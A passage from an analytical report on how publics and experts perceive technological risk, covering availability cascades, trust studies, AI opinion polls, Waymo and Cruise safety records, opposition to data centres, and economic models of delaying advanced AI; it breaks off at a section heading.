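Each round gives journalists and politicians more to repeat. Kuran and Sunstein call the whole process an *availability cascade*.

Their main example is Love Canal, where a chemical company had buried 21,000 tons of waste by 1953 and the local government later built a school and houses. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers reported burned children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door, organised protests and kept the story in the news. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency in 1978, and the governor, who faced a close election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more, days after newspapers reported a leaked chromosome-damage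 study that scientists later discredited. Congress then passed a law to clean up waste sites across the country, and had allocated $13.6 billion for this by 1994.

Kuran and Sunstein's claim that nobody has proved the Love Canal waste was a significant danger to anyone is less certain now. In 2011, Austin and colleagues, who studied former residents for New York State's health department, reported that babies born at Love Canal before the evacuation were about 40% more likely to be premature than babies elsewhere in upstate New York. The margin of error was wide and almost included no difference.

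The theory helps explain why people overlook the benefits they give up. Kuran and Sunstein point out that evidence about the dangers of driving and X-rays changed few habits, because everyone can see what they would lose without them. Most people can't see what they lose when a utility cancels a reactor, so they resist the alarm less.

A cascade can also spread a true belief. A 1982 television documentary about asbestos alarmed the British public, and the public was right to be alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good, and that the process can also run in reverse, with people dismissing a serious danger because everybody else seems calm. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the cascade the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. The idea is useful to anyone defending an unpopular technology, but a worry that spread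 through repetition may still be sound.

### What death counts leave out

To protect regulators from public pressure, Kuran and Sunstein proposed more peer review, more cost-benefit analysis and a government website with reliable risk information. They accept, though, that most people care not only about life years but also about consent, control, fairness and whether a danger threatens children.

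In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein's later work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue that judgments about risk express people's values, including their views on how society should be organised, and that leaving decisions to experts with a cost-benefit calculation hides disagreement over those values. They concede that hiding it may help by keeping a divisive fight out of the law, but they would still prefer procedures that are both rational and answerable to the public.

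Slovic's early results support part of this reply. Many of the people who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk already thought it killed few people in a normal year, so a leaflet listing death counts would probably not have changed their minds. An operator who gave the town some control over the plant might have been more likely to change them.

But the reply does not cover every fear. Japanese parents could refuse the HPV vaccine, so consent was not the issue. They refused it because they believed it had injured other girls, which the best evidence does not support. When a dispute is about whether a product causes an illness, expert evidence should count for more than dread.

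### Losing and regaining trust

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, tested the common belief that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear plant in their community. They rated how strongly each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Bad news, such as officials hiding a safety problem, got the highest rating far more often than good news, such as a year without problems. The good news that stood out was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant, which students said would make them trust the plant much more.

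Slovic offered several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad events are specific and get reported, while good management mostly leaves nothing to report. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible. And people who distrust a company avoid it, so they rarely have experiences that might change their minds.

The design exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a cover-up is a more extreme event than a quiet year. Later researchers also found that the effect depends on what people already believed. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) gave 396 people in Britain good and bad news about genetically modified food. Those with firm views for or against it mostly interpreted the news to fit those views, and only people in the middle gave clearly more weight to the bad news. In two surveys about nuclear power and food companies, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise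 found that the type of news and people's earlier trust in the industry made a difference.

Another limit is that Slovic may have mixed two kinds of trust. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, a review, describes this argument by Timothy Earle and others. *Social trust*, which is based on the belief that someone shares your values, survives bad news much better than *confidence*, which is based on a record of performance and can be destroyed by one failure. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, similarly summarise fifty years of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves.

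If this is right, a company that offers only a good safety record earns the more fragile kind of trust. This may also explain why many Europeans who lost confidence in one COVID-19 vaccine after countries paused its use in 2021 were willing to take another from the same health service. Lost trust can return, as it mostly did in Denmark after the HPV vaccine scare.

### What the public and experts think of AI

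AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which American experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, education and the economy. In that survey, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. A study cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than experts did, although both groups wanted regulation.

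This resembles the gap over nuclear power, but in Slovic's work researchers could check the experts' answers against death records. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, and the experts disagree with each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts who fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they might not be able to control. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire power and resources. The least worried experts also tended to know least about the arguments. Most AI experts chose to work on AI, which probably makes them as a group more hopeful than their evidence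 alone would.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Only 9% are now more excited than concerned.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive answers about AI in all of them. But the share of Americans who are positive could be 9% or 34%, depending on the question. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good and 55% more harm.

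In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe this risk exists. That may be true, but the wording was that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and few people would say they were not at all concerned about something described so loosely.

Other surveys suggest that control matters for AI much as it did for nuclear power. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. People were more open to it when a human reviewed its work. They were most willing to let it translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims.

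### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

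The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact of those outcomes would be.

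The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. Because the researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, they adjusted their results to allow for chance findings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
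| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If the critics were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen. Only one fell, and that drop disappeared when the researchers repeated the question. In the third study, the margin of error for impact runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 on a ten-point scale, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. People in every group also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

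The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Roser leaves surveys of volunteers like these out of his comparison because they can give badly wrong estimates of how many people hold a view. That matters less in an experiment, because random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair even if the sample is unusual.

The larger limitation is that participants did not have to choose between the two risks. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a regulator with ten staff has to divide their time between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics were mostly worried about these institutional effects, so the study addresses only part of their objection.

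### Which warnings people respond to

Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI people find most persuasive. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

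They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they have never experienced. The experiment did not test these explanations. It also used only three messages per theme, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. Several of the team work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to look for a winning theme. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a similar result from an earlier Seismic poll, in which extinction came last among public concerns about AI in every demographic group.

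This does not necessarily conflict with the 73% who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, because the two polls asked different things. Many people will say they are worried about extinction if a pollster raises it, but they may still find a message about their job more compelling.

A longer argument may also affect people differently from a single sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody restrains its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject and did not rise among the ten experts in the audience. People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are not typical of the public. The study also had no comparison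 group and did not measure whether the change lasted.

### From answers to actions

None of these surveys shows that people will change their vote, persuade a government to write stricter rules or stop using a product. So far, Americans have used AI more while liking it less (Quinnipiac, March 2026). McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. They are also among the heaviest chatbot users.

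Whether worry changes votes depends on what else voters care about. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, political elites and institutions mostly decide it. That may be why there is little AI regulation even though majorities repeatedly favour it in polls.

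*American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Heatmap poll in which 75% of Americans opposed a data centre near them. When Fox News asked opponents for their reasons, most named energy and water, and far fewer said they disliked AI. Local votes against data centres are firmer evidence of public action than any poll, but they may reflect concern about electricity bills more than fear of AI.

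Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which message they found most compelling, but did not count how many went on to sign a petition or contact a politician. A campaign could measure this at little cost by sending different messages to randomly chosen people and counting how many do either. The messages might rank differently on this measure, because in focus groups, people who were worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw the problem as political.

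## Records from driverless cars and data centres

Few of the worries about AI that Americans report to pollsters can be checked against records, but worries about driverless cars can. Operators must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the largest operator also publishes its mileage. Some cities and states have kept the cars out anyway, and these records make it possible to estimate what people lose from the delay. Voters and councils have also blocked data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, but their benefits are much harder to measure.

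### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

Waymo began as a Google project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, most of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares these miles with human driving as follows:

1. It takes police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove there.
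2. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.
4. It counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault, and every injury, including injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
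|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count that small, chance could easily have made it 9, but that would still be a reduction of 84%. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%, presumably because a driverless car can't do much to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

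The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has checked some of Waymo's account of its own safety. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the crash reports that driverless car companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, leaving out duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes. Researchers then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own figure.

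The two sources agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had data on few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. Much of the gap is probably because IIHS also counts crashes that only damaged property, which driverless cars seem to avoid less well. An early study of 7.1 million Waymo miles found the same pattern, with 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's extra weighting for busy neighbourhoods may also widen the gap by raising the human crash rate used for comparison in a dense city.

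Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers 56.7 million miles. A newer peer-reviewed study covers 127 million miles and matches them to human driving by place, day of the week and time of day. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and that 189 of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

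About half of the benefit comes at night, when more human drivers are drunk or tired. Driverless cars would have a smaller advantage over sober, alert drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Less of the benefit comes from the cars being newer. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021.

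### What the crash data leave out

Deaths are the biggest gap in the records. About 1.34 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to between three and four deaths, too few for a fair comparison. Counting crashes regardless of fault complicates the comparison further. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method would count that crash against its own car.

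The published comparison doesn't cover freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Boston and Minneapolis have snowy winters, so the record is weaker evidence about them than about Phoenix. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

The data also provide little information about other companies, because operators have to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the only company that published its mileage.

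Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their stop arms out in Atlanta and Austin. The company said its corrected software was in every car by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to NHTSA came after that date. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Nobody has reported a collision from these incidents, so injury rates don't reflect them, but parents still have good reason to object to cars illegally passing school buses.

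### RAND's forecast

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how many lives the United States would lose by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. They modelled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, people can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become 90% safer by 2035, take over 80% of driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by the same year, 2070. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures.

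The forecast greatly overestimated how fast the cars would spread. Nobody could buy one in 2020, and the automated systems that carmakers sell widely today still need a human ready to take over. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, or roughly one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. Public opposition explains little of the shortfall, because the companies did not have a car that could safely drive itself almost anywhere. The difference of 520,000 lives between the two scenarios should therefore not be attributed to backlash.

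RAND was too pessimistic about safety, at least for taxis on city streets. It assumed that cars would improve mainly by driving on public roads, so delaying sales would also delay improvement. But by 7.1 million miles Waymo had already cut injury crashes by 80% with a small fleet, which it had also trained in simulation and with human supervisors. A company can therefore make its cars much more than 10% safer before selling them to the public, so RAND overstated the trade-off between releasing cars early and making them safe.

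Kalra also warned that a backlash to one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company and said he had no influence on the research. A crash in San Francisco six years later tested her warning.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

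When Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Staff relied on a full video of the crash to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA.

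California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

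The crash did not halt the industry. Waymo kept its permits in the same city and expanded. California acted against one company that had withheld information, which did much less damage than a ban on all driverless cars would have. If Cruise had told regulators everything on the first day, it might have faced only a recall and a short suspension, so much of the responsibility for its collapse lies with its own managers. California's suspension of Cruise may well have prevented injuries too, but this is hard to establish. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that would normally be reported to the police, but there was no mileage to compare them against.

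### Fights over permits

Most current opposition to driverless taxis comes from people whose jobs they threaten. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed legalising driverless taxi pilots everywhere in the state except New York City, but she withdrew the plan about a month later. The city remains closed to Waymo, and *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes this to the mayor, labour unions and above all the taxi lobby. By then Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten other US cities.

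Massachusetts dropped a similar provision from an economic development bill in spring 2026, after a state official met union leaders. One of the unions represents more than 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Speakers at an October hearing in Cambridge warned about both safety and the economy (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

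Minneapolis came closer to a rule that targeted safety directly. Its council passed an ordinance requiring a human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless taxi (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). The wage requirement suggests that the ordinance was partly about jobs. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and an attempt to override the veto failed in October on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that supporters plan to try again.

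San Francisco already has driverless cars, and its complaints are more practical. The city took its concerns to Washington after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

It is hard to say how much of the delay in New York and Massachusetts counts as public concern. Taxi owners protecting the value of their businesses are commercial rivals, much like the fossil-fuel firms that gained from opposition to nuclear power. But drivers afraid of losing their livelihoods are also members of the public with a reasonable worry. Their lost income would be a real harm that a count of road deaths does not include.

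### Deaths per year of delay

How many people die because a city keeps driverless taxis out for a year? A rough estimate needs four assumptions:

1. The taxis would have driven 50 million miles that year, each replacing a mile that a person would have driven. For comparison, Waymo has driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles since it started there.
2. Human drivers in the city cause deaths at the national rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles.
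3. Driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, about the same as for injuries. Nobody has measured this.
4. Nothing except the ban is keeping the taxis out.

That gives

50 million × (1.34 ÷ 100 million) × 0.8 ≈ 0.5 deaths a year,

or one death every two years. The same 50 million miles would bring about ten fewer crashes with serious injuries, at the rates in Waymo's cities. The table changes the size of the delay.

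| What the delay holds back for a year | Miles a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis in a city with Boston's death rate | 50 million | 0.2 |
| Taxis in a city with the national death rate | 50 million | 0.5 |
| All of Waymo's current service | 208 million | 2 |
| Driverless cars covering 10% of US driving | 320 billion | 3,400 |
| Driverless cars covering 80% of US driving | 2.56 trillion | 27,000 |

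Boston's figure is lower because its streets are unusually safe. Awan reports that the national average overstates the risk of driving in Boston about threefold, while Memphis drivers are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as Boston's. A ban would therefore lead to many more deaths in Memphis than in Boston, where the political fight is.

Several of the assumptions probably make the loss look too large. Many New Yorkers who took a driverless taxi would otherwise have taken the subway, which is safer than a car. Waymo might also send the cars that New York refuses to another city, and the lives would be saved there instead. However, dividing deaths by total miles can understate how many deaths each driverless car prevents, because most crashes involve two vehicles and replacing either driver might prevent the death.

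RAND's two scenarios imply that a 20-year delay would lose 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay, which is close to the last row of the table. Delaying the adoption of driverless cars everywhere by a year eventually loses a year of benefits at the level of use reached decades later. A city's permit decision has that effect only if it slows the entire industry. So a critic of one city's ban can fairly claim that it causes a death every few years, but has to show that it holds back the technology everywhere before claiming thousands.

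### Votes and moratoriums on data centres

Opposition to data centres has spread faster than opposition to driverless cars. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict construction, on ballots in 10 states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) counts nearly 40 towns that rejected projects, and names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Such counts can differ because a town may vote on more than one measure, and because it isn't always clear which measures concern data centres.

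Such votes happen where opponents have already organised, so the results overstate opposition in a typical town. But they are consistent with the Heatmap poll, in which three-quarters of Americans opposed a data centre near them.

Other places have paused construction without a public vote. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents fought a proposed project whose eventual user was kept secret. Several counties in Georgia adopted shorter pauses that year. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with efficiency conditions. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin.

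### Opponents' reasons

The most common complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills, and the evidence is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one year's capacity auction to demand from data centres. In these auctions, power companies are paid to have plants ready when needed, and customers cover the cost through their bills. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, the legislature's research office concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that they were paying their share of costs at the time, but that growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

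Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew. A grid has large fixed costs, and more customers can share them. This helps hold prices down only while the utility has enough spare capacity to serve the new customers without building new plants.

Data centres' water use is a small problem nationally but sometimes a large one locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, less than half a day of the country's public water supply. But in The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

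The best-known evidence about air pollution comes from Memphis. In 2025 an environmental law group photographed 35 gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, near neighbourhoods that already had poor air. The site had no air permit, and the company said temporary turbines did not need one. The county later approved 15 turbines. Han, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Unpaid Toll* that the health costs of American data centres, mostly from the power plants that supply them, could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030. The estimate depends heavily on how much cleaner the grid gets.

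The best-documented complaint is that residents have no say. The Dalles went to court to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper, and released the figures only when it settled the case. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed non-disclosure agreements about a project, and residents learned from a local news site that Amazon was the intended user.

### Benefits, and whether projects move

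Supporters of data centres point first to their economic benefits. The Virginia study estimated that the data centre industry supports 74,000 jobs, adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, and pays close to a third of local revenue in some counties. But most of the jobs are in construction, and a typical finished building employs only about 50 people.

The larger claim is that AI companies need the computing power, and that blocking data centres slows medical research and economic growth. This is plausible, but no published study seems to have estimated how much research or growth the blocked projects would have produced. The most commonly quoted figure comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, which found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. That is the announced price of the buildings,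 and it doesn't measure their value to users or how many of the companies built elsewhere.

Some blocked data centre projects go ahead elsewhere or under different rules. Tucson's council unanimously rejected its project in August 2025, and the developer went ahead with plans for the same site under county rules, with a cooling design that uses far less water. During Singapore's pause, developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which went from having almost no data centres to being one of Asia's busiest markets. As a hypothetical example, if a $10 billion project moves to another state, costs 5% more to build and opens a year late, the loss is $500 million plus a year's use of the building, rather than the $10 billion that a tally of blocked projects records.

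When a town votes down a data centre and the developer builds it elsewhere, the harm moves with it. The first town keeps its water, and another town, perhaps with less money for lawyers, gets the turbines. If most projects relocate this way, opponents and supporters both overstate what a local vote achieves. One town's refusal does the country little harm, but if nearly every town refused, developers would run out of sites and the country would have less computing power, which could hurt it badly.

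### Comparing the two

Critics of New York's ban on driverless taxis know that human drivers make the trips instead, so they can compare injuries per mile. But when a vote blocks a data centre, its critics usually don't know what will replace it. The replacement might be a building in the next county, a smaller AI model or nothing at all, and the effect of the vote would be different in each case.

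Refusing a data centre and refusing driverless taxis also differ in who loses. A town that refuses a data centre avoids noise, pollution and perhaps higher utility bills. It loses mainly tax revenue, because the people who would use the computers live all over the world, so its residents can have sound reasons to vote no even if the country as a whole loses. A city that refuses driverless taxis bears most of the loss itself, because the people its human drivers injure are mostly its own residents.

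## Economic models of delaying advanced AI

Most opponents of data centres want to protect their own towns. Other people want governments to slow the most advanced AI everywhere, because they fear that humans could lose control of it, perhaps permanently.

Nuclear power and modified crops are a poor guide to whether to delay advanced AI because the harm they could do had limits. People could learn from Chernobyl, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone, and no accident record can show how likely that is. AI's possible benefits are also larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes outcomes ranging from human extinction to economic growth approaching 20% to 30% a year.

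Economists therefore can't add up past deaths as they did for Germany's reactors, so they ask how much risk the benefits would justify, or how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that advanced AI would save 6 million lives a year, and that 8 billion people are alive. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. If the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by some amount *d*, it saves 8 billion × *d* lives on average. The delay pays if

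*d* > 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

If AI would save 60 million lives a year, the threshold is 0.75 points. Saving that many would mean preventing nearly all deaths, since Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

The calculation counts only people alive now. It also assumes that a delay postpones the benefits by a year without destroying them, so a two-year delay doubles the threshold and a permanent ban needs a different calculation. It assumes, too, that delay reduces the risk. If nobody uses the extra year to make AI safer, there may be no benefit to offset the lost lives.

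Counting life years instead of deaths may make delay easier to justify. If AI mainly gave old people another 10 years of life, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the higher threshold would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.19.

How easily a year's delay could meet a threshold of under one point depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The table shows the share of the total risk that the delay would have to remove.

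| Chance that AI kills everyone without a delay | If AI saves 6 million lives a year | If AI saves 60 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | Impossible |
| 5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 75% | 0.1% | 1% |

Published estimates cover most of this range. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, a 2022 forecast of 25% from the group Samotsvety, and a 2026 example from the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, that uses 75%. These numbers are all judgments, and they don't all describe the same event. Some refer to a permanent loss of human control, which people might survive.

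### Jones on growth and extinction

The break-even calculation measures AI's benefits in lives, but many of the expected benefits are financial. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for getting richer.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to run it, and should continue as long as

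chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth in consumption.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For the average American it is roughly 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should keep using AI until that value reaches 10. The value rises as people get richer, because extra money does less for them and being alive matters more.

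How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

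The first result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the AI should never run, because the value of a year of life at which it should stop falls to 5, and a year of life is already worth 6.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at adoption, and allows AI to lengthen lives. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that society should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

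| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk of extinction, because welfare has a ceiling that rich people are already near. Longer lives raise it a great deal because, as Jones explains, a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", so neither loses value as people get richer. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore reasonably accept much more risk than someone who wants it mainly for economic growth, who should accept very little.

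For AI that takes over most important decisions, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The second finding reverses only if welfare has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

Jones says that he made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many people would disagree. His model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people because they gain more from extra consumption, although the risk would fall on both.

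The model's main gap for decisions about delay is that society can only use the AI or not use it, and waiting doesn't make it safer. In an online extension of the model, Houlden (2024) added safety progress during a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had failed to find the best answer, and in some cases it is best to pause.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on damage that cannot be undone

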